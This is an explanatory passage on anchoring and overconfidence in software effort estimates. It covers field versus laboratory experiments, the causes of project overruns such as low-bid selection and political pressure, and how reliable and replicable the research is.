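| 7. Taking a team's widest range | Overprecision | The same five teams and one project |
| 8. Blacking out text | Irrelevant text | 171 developers, apparently a small benefit |
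| 9. Asking how likely a range is | Overprecision | No comparison with the usual question |
| 10. Planning poker | Anchoring on a colleague's number | A plausible mechanism, which the group experiment did not test |

The table omits recalling past errors from memory because the only randomised test found that it left the maximum unchanged. The order of the third and fourth methods is debatable. The study of the architecture workshop had the better design because attendance was randomly assigned, but the study of the workshop on biases had many more participants and measured the judgement itself.

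The two methods at the top change what estimators see or what happens to their answers, and don't rely on people noticing their own bias. Developers in the customer experiment, for example, did not believe the number had affected them. These methods are also easier to keep up, since a company can go on filtering specifications and logging hours after people have forgotten the workshop.

Neither method would help with overconfidence about finished work, such as the spreadsheets in Panko's experiments, or about how much time an AI tool saves.

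## Do laboratory effects hold in industrial projects?

Laboratory effects hold only partly in industrial projects. When Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 46 companies to estimate software projects, a client's low budget reduced estimates much less than a similar figure had in the laboratory, and the length of the specification made little difference, but a tight deadline cut estimates by a third. Shifts of this size could produce overruns as large as those reported in industry surveys. The habit of choosing low bids could do the same, and few studies have data that would separate the two causes.

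### Forty-six companies and five projects

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, a 2011 paper by Jørgensen and Grimstad, reports a field experiment, in which people do their normal paid work but receive randomly assigned information. The researchers paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five software projects.

Jørgensen described the design in his 2008 talk. The companies came from twelve countries in Eastern Europe and Asia, 15 of them from Russia. Their fees ranged from $400 to $4,000 and averaged about $1,500, and they planned to spend between 40 and 200 work-hours on the five estimates. Only people with experience of similar projects could take part. The companies believed this was an ordinary assignment, not an experiment. They knew they would not be invited to build the systems and that their job was to give realistic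 estimates.

Some companies received the original specification of a project and others an altered one. There were four alterations:

- **Length.** The same text filled three pages instead of twelve.
- **Budget.** A passage near the beginning gave a preliminary budget of $10,000, or about 100 work-hours at typical prices where the system would be built. It added that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the cost, and that the client would extend it if necessary.
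- **Deadline.** The client expected work to start on 3 February 2008 and the system to launch on 23 February, with all testing done.
- **Old system.** The specification mentioned how little effort had gone into the system that the new one would replace.

| Alteration | Median with altered text (companies) | Median with original text (companies) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages instead of twelve | 295 hours (24) | 330 hours (22) | −11% |
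| Budget of $10,000 | 724 hours (23) | 956 hours (23) | −24% |
| Three-week deadline | 142 hours (24) | 214 hours (21) | −34% |

The information about the old system also lowered the median estimate, but not significantly.

In a 2008 talk, Jørgensen called the effects of both the budget and the deadline significant. According to Simula's abstract of the 2011 paper, however, only the deadline led to a large, statistically significant decrease.

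The two results disagree, but both were close to the threshold for statistical significance, so they don't show that deadlines matter and budgets don't. Companies' estimates for the same work varied widely. For the project with the altered budget, they ranged from 240 to 3,371 hours, with the middle half between 649 and 1,316. If the estimates follow a skewed (log-normal) curve with that spread, the 95% confidence interval for the budget's effect runs from roughly a 45% reduction to a 3% increase. The same calculation for the deadline gives a range from a 57% reduction to a 1% increase.

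### The same anchor in two settings

The budget alteration resembles the experiment in which a customer expected the work to take 50 hours. In both, the anchor was about a tenth of what people estimated without it.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 50 hours | about 100 hours |
| Estimate without the anchor | 456 hours (average) | 956 hours (median) |
| Estimate with the anchor | 99 hours (average) | 724 hours (median) |
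| Reduction | 78% | 24% |
| Anchoring index | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Index in doublings | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The field index is (724 − 956) ÷ (100 − 956), or 0.27. By this measure, the anchor was about a third as strong as in the laboratory. Measured in doublings, it was less than a fifth as strong. A reduction of 78% is also well outside the rough confidence interval for the field result.

Comparing averages with medians probably exaggerates the difference but can hardly explain all of it. If the low-anchor group's median was near its average of 99 hours, a 24% reduction would require a control median of about 130 hours. The control average was 456 hours, so the control estimates would have to be far more skewed than the companies' estimates were.

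A more serious problem is that the anchor the companies read was a sum of money, $10,000. The conversion to 100 hours appears in brackets in the talk, perhaps as a note for the audience, and assumes a price of $100 an hour. The companies' fees suggest that they charged much less. If the lowest fee paid for 40 hours of estimation and the highest for 200, their rates were between $10 and $20 an hour. A company that charged $20 an hour would have read $10,000 as 500 hours, a much milder anchor. The index would then be (724 − 956) ÷ (500 − 956), or 0.51, about the same as in ordinary anchoring experiments. So part of the shrinkage in the effect may come from a weaker anchor rather than from the setting.

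The disclaimers also differed. Laboratory participants read that the customer knew very little, whereas the companies read that the client would pay more if the system cost more, which gave the companies a better reason to ignore the figure.

The effect of document length was also smaller in the field. In the laboratory, lengthening the document from one page to seven raised the average estimate by 48%. In the field, lengthening it from three pages to twelve raised the median estimate by 12%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The laboratory documents differed more in length, but this explains only part of the gap, since each doubling of the page count raised estimates by about 15% in the laboratory and 6% in the field.

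### Why the deadline kept its effect

According to Simula's abstract, the deadline's effect was almost as large in the field as in the laboratory. This is odd, because a short schedule should make a project take more effort. More people have to work at the same time, and they spend more hours coordinating.

Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, suggest that totally irrelevant information loses most of its influence in the field, but information that is relevant to the work and misleading about the effort can keep a large influence. For example, a company has to take account of a deadline when it plans the work, so a careful estimator can't simply ignore it. They conclude that companies should put more emphasis on neutralising this kind of information and less on removing what is plainly irrelevant.

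The advice is sensible, but the distinction rests largely on one deadline in one project. A client's budget is about as relevant to a project as its schedule, yet the budget's effect shrank. The deadline's effect also has other possible explanations, including wishful thinking, which Jørgensen mentions. Estimators may have reasonably inferred from the three-week deadline that the client wanted something simple. Or the deadline may have worked as a numerical anchor, since one person working full time for three weeks supplies about 120 hours, close to the median of 142.

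### What made the companies harder to influence?

Jørgensen lists several features of laboratory experiments that could inflate the effects measured. Participants have little time, so they may rely on surface features such as the length of a document. They only partly follow their usual procedures, they sometimes lack the relevant expertise, and they work alone. The 46 companies, by contrast, had relevant experience, were paid, and had on average between 8 and 40 hours for each project.

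All of this changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Earlier results make payment and experience less likely explanations. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the wheel-of-fortune effect, and more experienced developers followed the anchor about as much as others when they estimated their lines of code per hour. Time and ordinary working procedures are more promising explanations, though nobody seems to have varied them separately.

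Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022) argues that if participants in an experiment don't know enough to give a plausible answer, their answers must come from something other than the specification, such as a round number or what the client seems to want. Its example is Gren and Berntsson Svensson's study of obsolete requirements, in which five weeks was the most common answer among the students who estimated in weeks. The specification must have had some influence, because groups randomly assigned different specifications gave clearly different estimates. But the argument does give a reason to expect large effects in the laboratory, where participants have little besides such cues on which to base an estimate.

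In the same family of experiments, obsolete requirements that made up a fifth to a quarter of the list raised the average estimate by 120% among master's students and by 80% among practitioners who estimated their colleagues' work. Two teams, studied without random assignment, overestimated their own upcoming work by 34% and 40%. Gren and Berntsson Svensson put the error at about twice the percentage of obsolete requirements, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

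The effect therefore shrank as the setting became more realistic, but it was still large among people who had to do the work themselves.

### What the field experiment still lacked

The 46 companies faced no consequences if their estimates were wrong. In ordinary business, a company that promises 700 hours and needs 950 loses money or disappoints a client. Those consequences might have made the estimators more careful and reduced the budget's effect.

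In a real bidding round, the client's budget might instead lower bids more than it did here, because a company that hopes to win a contract has a reason to stay close to the budget. These companies had no such reason. Some of that effect would be strategic, with companies bidding low while privately expecting more work.

The experiment also did not include actual hours for the five systems, so, as in the laboratory, nobody can tell which group's estimates were more accurate.

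Jørgensen's *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes* reports an experiment that came closer to ordinary bidding. Thirty outsourcing companies bid for a software project. Some bid first on a reduced version of the specification and then on the full one, and the others did the reverse. The order led to important differences in bids for the same project. This resembles the sequence effects found at seminars, where one estimate influenced the next.

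### How large are real overruns?

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen cover ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002 and conclude that the average overrun is 30% to 40%. Three of the surveys reported typical cost overruns of 33% or 34%, and in most surveys between 60% and 80% of projects exceeded their budget or schedule. Many of these overruns were small. In a Dutch survey, 70% of projects went over budget, but only 28% did so by 10% or more.

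The 89% cost overrun in the Standish Group's 1994 "Chaos Report" is much more famous, but Moløkken and Jørgensen doubt it. The consultancy refused to explain how it had chosen its sample, calling the details "business secrets". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than planned, so respondents would have had to enter them as overruns of less than 20%.

None of the other surveys used a random sample, and the known response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Many relied on accounts from managers, who may understate overruns and blame the customer for them.

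In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) review studies that compared predicted with actual time and report a lower figure, a median overrun of about 20% in software projects of at least 100 work-hours. Small tasks showed no general tendency to be underestimated. The surveys' 30% to 40% may be higher partly because a few disastrous projects raise an average much more than a median.

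### Could anchors account for a 30% overrun?

The laboratory effects could be large enough to matter in industrial projects. If 956 hours is the right estimate for the project with the altered budget, a company that estimated 724 hours would overrun by 32% (956 ÷ 724 − 1). If 214 hours is right for the project with the deadline, a company that estimated 142 hours would overrun by 51%.

But that would require most projects to have a misleading figure of this kind, and the surveys did not measure how many do. Misleading information can also raise estimates, as obsolete requirements, irrelevant text and long documents do. Anchoring explains a general tendency to overrun only if the numbers estimators see are usually too low. This is an assumption about clients and managers, though a plausible one, because clients want low prices and managers want early deliveries.

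Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe what looks like anchoring in a large software project. A Norwegian public agency announced the project with an initial budget of €25 million, and most bids implied costs close to that sum. The project eventually cost about €80 million and was cancelled, although the agency later restarted it and got a good system. The budget may well have anchored the bidders' estimates. But the bidders also knew what the client expected to pay and had good reason to bid close to it, so we can't tell from this case how much of the error was due to bias.

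### Choosing the lowest estimate

The winner's curse can make projects overrun on average even when estimators are unbiased, because a low bid may reflect overlooked work instead of efficiency. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for its size:

expected overrun = (1 − ρ × s) × (1 − w)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s is the standard deviation of actual effort divided by that of estimated effort, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average of all the estimates. The formula assumes that the estimates are right on average.

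In Jørgensen's example, ρ is 0.6, s is 0.5 and w is 0.5, so the result is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the winner's is 500, only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the 500-hour difference reflects a real saving. The winner can therefore expect to need 1,000 − 150 = 850 hours, 350 more than it promised.

Those 350 hours are 35% of the average estimate but 70% of the winner's own estimate, which is what companies usually measure an overrun against. Measured that way, and with the same values of ρ and s, a client who chose an estimate only about a third below the average would get an overrun of 33%. Selection alone could therefore produce the figure in the surveys, without any bias in anyone's judgement.

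Selection can cause overruns even without a bidding round. A company that chooses among its own proposals will tend to start those that look cheap, and nobody learns how accurate the rejected estimates were. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) makes the same point about transport, arguing that overruns are bound to arise whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead.

Selection bias may have a smaller effect in practice than the formula allows. Jørgensen (2013) tested for the effect in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, with professionals who estimated a set of tasks and then completed them. Selection could explain much of the overrun. Evidence from industry was consistent with a substantial effect, though Jørgensen acknowledges that this evidence has other explanations.

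An observational study by Jørgensen adds some support. It analysed 111,487 small projects from a web marketplace for programmers, all with at least two bidders and a price of $100 or more. When the client chose a bid 25% below the average, failures were 9% more frequent than with an average bid from an equally skilled provider. Failure meant a very poor rating from the client or cancellation after a dispute, so the study gives no direct evidence about overruns. Clients who look for low prices may also differ in other ways, for example by describing their projects less carefully.

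The winner's curse is worse when bidders know less about the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a case in which 35 companies bid for the same system, 17 of which had taken part in a preliminary study of it. Those 17 bid up to 70% more on average, so a client who wanted a low price would have tended to choose a company that knew less about the work. Yet a very low bid isn't always a mistake. When seven companies bid for another project and then all built it, the one whose estimate was only 18% of the median finished on time, within its estimate and with good quality.

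Clients can reduce the problem of over-optimistic bids without improving anyone's judgement. In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen advises them not to invite many bidders when price is important, and not to give price much weight when they can't assess the bidders' competence.

### New requirements and political pressure

A project that grows will exceed its estimate even if the estimate was accurate for the work originally planned. If a team drops features to stay within budget, the project can meet its estimate even if the estimate was too low for the original plan. A survey that compares only the original estimate with the final cost can't separate the effects of these changes from errors of judgement.

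Some estimates are too low because somebody wanted them to be. In one survey that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, 66% of information technology professionals said they had lied in connection with forecasts of cost and time. Another study found that deliberate distortion was rare, but that managers often demanded lower estimates without suggesting how to reduce the work. Both samples were small, and it is hard to say when pressure turns into deception, since a developer who gives in to a manager may come to believe the lower figure.

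The size of a measured cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate researchers use. Across 31 large Norwegian road projects, the average overrun was 0% compared with the budget set when the project started, but 53% compared with the earlier estimate parliament had seen when deciding whether to build. Deception could explain the difference, because approval depended on the early estimate. It could also arise because projects that looked cheap were more likely to be selected, or because the roads became more ambitious during planning.

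### When the estimate changes the work

An estimate can affect how long the work takes. Developers may spend surplus hours on extra testing or improvements that nobody requested, and they may hurry if they have too few hours.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study of software teams whose clients had negotiated their estimates down. Productivity was higher with reductions of up to about 20% than with no reduction, but it tended to fall with larger cuts. In an experiment, programmers made more errors when the researchers set the estimate 40% below what the programmers' earlier work suggested.

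Rewards for accuracy can have a similar effect. One company paid project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates, and accuracy improved greatly the following year, but productivity fell. The leaders had raised their estimates to figures they were almost certain to meet and then used up the spare hours. The company soon dropped the bonus.

Actual effort is not a neutral standard for judging an estimate, because the estimate can affect how much work developers do. If a low budget leads a company to estimate 724 hours for a system that needs 956, its developers might cut testing and finish in 800. The records would show a 10% overrun, although the estimate was 24% too low for the system the client requested. Overrun statistics can thus hide some of an anchor's effect, which appears later as defects.

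### Evidence that could separate the causes

Most surveys of overruns collected an estimate, a final cost and a manager's opinion of what went wrong. Moløkken and Jørgensen found little extensive analysis of the reasons for them. Companies seldom keep the data that would distinguish one possible cause from another.

| Possible cause | Pattern it would produce | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading budgets and deadlines | Larger overruns when estimators saw a low figure | Projects in which chance decides who sees the figure, and the estimators then do the work |
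| Choosing low estimates | Overruns concentrated among accepted low bids | Every estimate, including rejected ones, and actual effort for a random sample |
| Changes of scope | Extra hours mainly on later requirements | Separate logs for the original requirements and for each change |
| Political pressure | Official estimates below private ones | Confidential estimates made before any negotiation |
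| Estimates that shape the work | Actual hours that follow the estimate, with differences in features or defects | Random variation in the estimate that developers are given, and measures of quality |

A client that commissions many small systems could test together whether showing bidders a budget and choosing the lowest bid cause overruns. It would show the budget to a random half of the bidders. In a random half of the projects, it would draw the winner by lot from all the competent companies instead of taking the cheapest. The winners would build the systems, and the client would log changes to the requirements separately. If projects still overran by 30% when the winner was drawn by lot and had not seen a budget, neither the client's figure nor the choice of a low bid could be responsible.

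## How sound is the body of experiments?

The experiments are good evidence that anchors shift software estimates and that developers' ranges are usually too narrow, but weaker evidence of how large these effects are. Many samples were small, researchers had room to choose which results to report, and several findings come from one research group. The general anchoring effect is much better established, because psychologists have replicated it with thousands of people.

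### How many significant results are wrong?

*Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 150 randomly chosen experiments published between 2002 and 2013. It found about twice as many statistically significant results as would be expected if researchers analysed their data neutrally and published all their results.

The expected number of significant results depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. In a workshop talk, *Are most published research findings in empirical software engineering wrong*, Jørgensen (2015) works through an example with 1,000 tests, half of them on real effects. He assumes a power of 30%, which he considers the best case for the field. With the usual threshold of p = 0.05, 150 of the 500 tests on real effects and 25 of the other 500 would be significant. That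 is 17.5% of all tests, but in the experiments he reviewed, more than 50% were significant.

Two kinds of bias could explain the gap. Researchers may change measures or exclude people until a result becomes significant, and non-significant results may stay unpublished. The example assumes that researchers turn 20% of the non-significant results into significant ones and leave 40% of the rest unpublished.

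| Result of the test | Real effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Significant without any bias | 150 | 25 |
| Made significant by the researchers' choices | 70 | 95 |
| Not significant, published | 168 | 228 |
| Not significant, unpublished | 112 | 152 |

Journals would then contain 736 results, 340 of them significant (46%). Of the significant results, 120 (35%) would report an effect that does not exist. If only 30% of the tested effects are real, Jørgensen puts this share at about 45%, although the levels of bias in the table would make it 56%.

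These figures describe software engineering as a whole, and they depend on how plausible the tested effects were before the experiments. Psychologists had found anchoring many times before anyone tested it on developers. If 90% of the tested effects are real, then under the same assumptions only about 6% of the significant results are wrong.

More surprising findings deserve more doubt. In *How should we (not) design empirical studies of software development*, Jørgensen and Grimstad report an experiment in which people estimated how long they would spend on e-mail the next day, after seeing anchors between 5 minutes and 22 hours. The median estimate rose from 7.5 to 30 minutes among mixed-handed people but fell from 10 to 7.5 minutes among strongly right- or left-handed people. They suggest that the connection between the brain's hemispheres may explain the difference and say that several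 of their other studies support this. But the groups had only 8 to 17 people each, so this pattern could easily arise by chance.

The practices that produce false results seem to be common. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2016 paper's small survey, in which 67% of researchers had tested hypotheses they thought of after seeing the data. Fifty-five percent had changed their rules for excluding data after seeing how this affected the results, and 69% had reported only the measures or tests that gave the strongest results. Romano and colleagues also interviewed nine experimenters about threats to the validity of their studies, and none mentioned researcher bias.

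Jørgensen showed how easily such choices produce a spurious result by using them to find that authors with longer surnames write more complex texts. He tried several measures of complexity on 20 publications, reported only the two that supported the claim, and removed two observations. The correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.007).

### Why small experiments exaggerate effects

Suppose an anchor raises estimates by 20 hours, and estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 40 hours. An experiment with 17 people per group has about 30% power. Its result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 28 hours, so every significant result exaggerates the effect. If many teams ran this experiment and published only the significant increases, the average published effect would be about 37 hours, nearly twice the real one. With 100 people per group, the average would be about 21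 hours.

Effort estimates are especially noisy, which makes large samples more important. Jørgensen and Grimstad mention an experiment by Grimstad in which the same professional's estimates of the same task on different occasions differed by 71% on average.

Some effects shrank when researchers repeated the experiments. The gap between the usual request for an estimate and the question about the first week fell from a factor of 2.6 to 1.7, and the effect of the previous task fell from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.6.

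This kind of exaggeration is a problem for some anchoring results but not all. Aranda's comparison of two anchors involved 17 people, so an ordinary test could have found a significant difference only if Cohen's d was about 1.0 or more. The experiment in which 374 developers estimated their lines of code per hour had groups large enough for a d of 0.2 to be significant, so its d of at least 0.7 owes little to exaggeration.

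### Which findings have other teams repeated?

Much of the research on software estimates comes from Jørgensen and his colleagues at Simula. Independent replication matters because researchers tend to confirm their own findings. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi, 2026) cites a review of replications in effort prediction and pair programming. Replications that included the original researchers reported confirmation about eight times as often as those by outsiders. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since outsiders often change the procedure.

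The table compares evidence from Simula's researchers and their co-authors with evidence from other teams. It may miss some small replications.

| Finding | Simula and co-authors | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number shifts a judgement | Customer's expectation, questions about hours, lines of code | Aranda (clear only for the high anchor); Wyrich and colleagues (ratings of code) |
| Unneeded text raises estimates | Irrelevant passages | Gren and Berntsson Svensson (obsolete requirements) |
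| Ranges contain the actual effort too seldom | Industrial projects, student projects, maintenance tasks | Connolly and Dean (students' own programs) |
| The requested confidence level hardly affects the width of ranges | Students and professionals | Budescu and Du (a similar pattern outside software) |
| The previous task, the request format or the direction of comparison shifts estimates | Several experiments | None known |
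| Managers prefer narrow ranges | Two studies | None known in software |
| A client's budget or deadline lowers companies' estimates | 46 companies | None known |

The first and third findings are the most secure. Connolly and Dean published their result in 1997 and Simula's later studies of ranges confirmed it, so in that case the Norwegian group was the outside team. The last three findings most need outside tests, and the field experiment with 46 companies would be the most expensive to repeat.

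To its credit, the Simula group has published repetitions with weak results, including p-values of 0.19 and 0.3, which suggests that it does not hide disappointing findings. It has also asked others to check its work. Jørgensen and Grimstad describe a trial in which a company randomly allocated three ways of asking about uncertainty to its software projects. Asking for the probability of a large overrun worked better than the traditional request for a maximum. They call the results convincing but give no figures, and they warn readers not to trust researchers who report favourable results for their own inventions.

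Jørgensen gives a good example of why that warning matters. In studies that compared them, estimation models based on similar past projects looked more accurate than regression models. When he removed the studies whose authors were evaluating their own model, regression looked better.

Replications of any kind are rare in this field. Shepperd and colleagues found only 28 in effort estimation, which probably has hundreds or thousands of papers, according to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024). Destefanis and colleagues searched one database for replications in all of software engineering from 2021 to 2025 and found ten, only six of which gave a clear basis for their verdict.

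A repetition can also be too small to confirm or contradict the original finding, as was the case for the experiment on sequence effects. The repetition, with 17 professionals, found no significant difference. The original d was 0.68, but with samples of these sizes a repetition could have produced a d anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.8 by chance alone.

### Checks from psychology

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. For anchoring, they used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The effect was significant in the expected direction for all four questions in all 36 samples, which neither chance nor selective publication can explain.

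The four values of d, from 1.17 to 2.42, exceeded the original 0.93. This doesn't show that anchoring has become stronger, because the original figure averages 15 questions and comes from a different design. The effects varied between samples, perhaps because some participants knew more about Chicago or Everest, but they differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and elsewhere.

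*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, is a better guide to the average size. Its estimate is 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884, and the effect stays large after correction for what the published abstract calls "extensive publication bias". But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between effects rather than sampling error, so an average over such different situations, however precise, is little help in predicting the effect of a budget stated on the first page of a specification.

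Correcting for bias matters more for numbers that people happen to see but aren't asked to consider. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, concludes that readers can't take the published evidence on such incidental anchors at face value. This criticism weakens the claim that any number on a page, such as a version number, will shift an estimate. It doesn't apply to the customer's and manager's figures in the software experiments, because those were suggested answers to the question itself.

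*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested more directly what strengthens anchoring, with 1,968 participants. Its researchers preregistered their plans before collecting data. Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep other things in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor carried less information about the answer, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. Incentives made little or no difference, although the meta-analysis suggests that they weaken anchoring.

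Insufficient adjustment fits these results better than selective recall does, which weakens the case for selective recall as an explanation of anchoring in software estimates. Selective recall is still consistent with most of the findings.

Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing hypotheses and exclusions after seeing the data, but it has limits when estimates include a few extreme values. Klein and colleagues planned their analyses in advance but still had to revise some, particularly for anchoring, because the answers were so erratic. A brief search found no preregistered anchoring experiments with developers from 2025 or 2026. A search also found no systematic review of cognitive biases in software engineering more recent than the one by Mohanani and colleagues, which covers studies only up to 2016.

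### Students and professionals

Student samples are good enough to show that anchoring exists, since Klein and colleagues found that the setting made little difference. It is less clear whether student samples give an accurate estimate of the effect's size, and comparisons with professionals have produced conflicting results.

Obsolete requirements raised students' estimates more than practitioners', but students' ranges contained the actual effort more often than industrial teams' ranges did. Borowa and colleagues also found that practitioners made more biased statements about software architecture than students did.

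None of these is a fair test of the effect of experience, because the two groups worked on different things. In Borowa and colleagues' study, students discussed coursework while practitioners discussed their employers' systems, and the researchers suspect that the practitioners were attached to what they had built. The label "student" is also misleading, since 13 of the 16 students had already worked in the industry.

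A better comparison would give both groups the same task. Wyrich and colleagues did this, but too few of their professionals saw an anchor for a firm conclusion. The best evidence within the profession is still the question about lines of code, where experience did not clearly reduce anchoring.

### Seminars and invented tasks

Jørgensen and Grimstad report that their group had run about 30 small experiments a year since 2004, mostly as part of talks at industry seminars. This is cheap, and the seminars attract experienced professionals who would otherwise be expensive to hire. But 30 experiments a year would produce one or two significant results by chance even if none of the effects existed. Without a public list of all the experiments, readers of the published papers can't tell how many found no significant effect.

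The time pressure at seminars may also enlarge the effects, since the metastudy suggests that mental load strengthens anchoring.

Jørgensen and Grimstad defend artificial tasks, arguing that they can isolate a mechanism and show that an effect exists. Jo Hannay and Jørgensen argued this at greater length in a 2008 paper on deliberately artificial designs. In software engineering experiments published between 1993 and 2002, researchers nearly always treated artificiality as a weakness.

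One experiment shows what artificiality can achieve. Professionals estimated an extension to a ticketing system, and some also read that the client would use their efficiency on this job to help choose the provider of a new system. They estimated 40 hours, compared with 100 in the control group. In real bidding, a low figure might simply be a tactic to win the contract. Here, the instructions promised that the client would never see the estimate, which removes that motive and leaves wishful thinking as a likely cause. (Some participants may also have honestly planned to work faster.)

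One objection to artificial tasks is that they lack variety. An experiment with hundreds of participants may still use only one specification, and a different one might give a different result. *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, a set of responses to Klein and colleagues, makes this criticism of psychology, where researchers often use a single scenario to represent a whole class of situations. Repeating the same scenario with more people does not solve this problem. Software experiments, including the one with 46 companies, have the same weakness.

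Jørgensen and Grimstad answer that researchers should generalise from theory and several kinds of argument, not mainly from statistics. Their answer would be more persuasive if the theory of anchoring were settled. Nobody seems to have predicted that a deadline would keep most of its effect in the field while a budget would lose much of its effect, and the difference was explained only afterwards. Researchers therefore need field experiments to estimate the size of an effect in industry, and Jørgensen himself considers such experiments underused.

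### Do researchers look only for errors?

Jørgensen also objects that researchers study biases more than good judgement, so the overall picture is "strongly biased towards demonstration of poor performance". This objection applies especially to anchoring experiments. When the anchor carries no information, participants can do no better than ignore it, so the experiment can only reveal mistakes.

Developers often judge well. The teams in three industrial projects estimated their total effort to within 15%, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. In the course slides *Empirical Methods and Evidence-Based Decisions in Software Engineering*, Jørgensen (2017) grants that intuitive judgement is fast, cheap and sometimes as good as more scientific methods.

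The objection that researchers find errors because they look for them is weaker for overconfidence. Comparing ranges with actual effort can reveal good calibration as easily as bad, and it did when researchers asked professionals how likely the effort was to fall between half and double their estimate. The search for errors therefore can't alone explain the low hit rates for 90% ranges.

A fairer test of anchoring would use numbers that estimators encounter at work, such as clients' budgets, colleagues' guesses and the hours spent on earlier projects. Researchers could show these numbers to a random half of the estimators and compare both groups' estimates with the actual effort. If most such numbers are informative, developers who move towards them may be right more often than experiments with uninformative numbers suggest.
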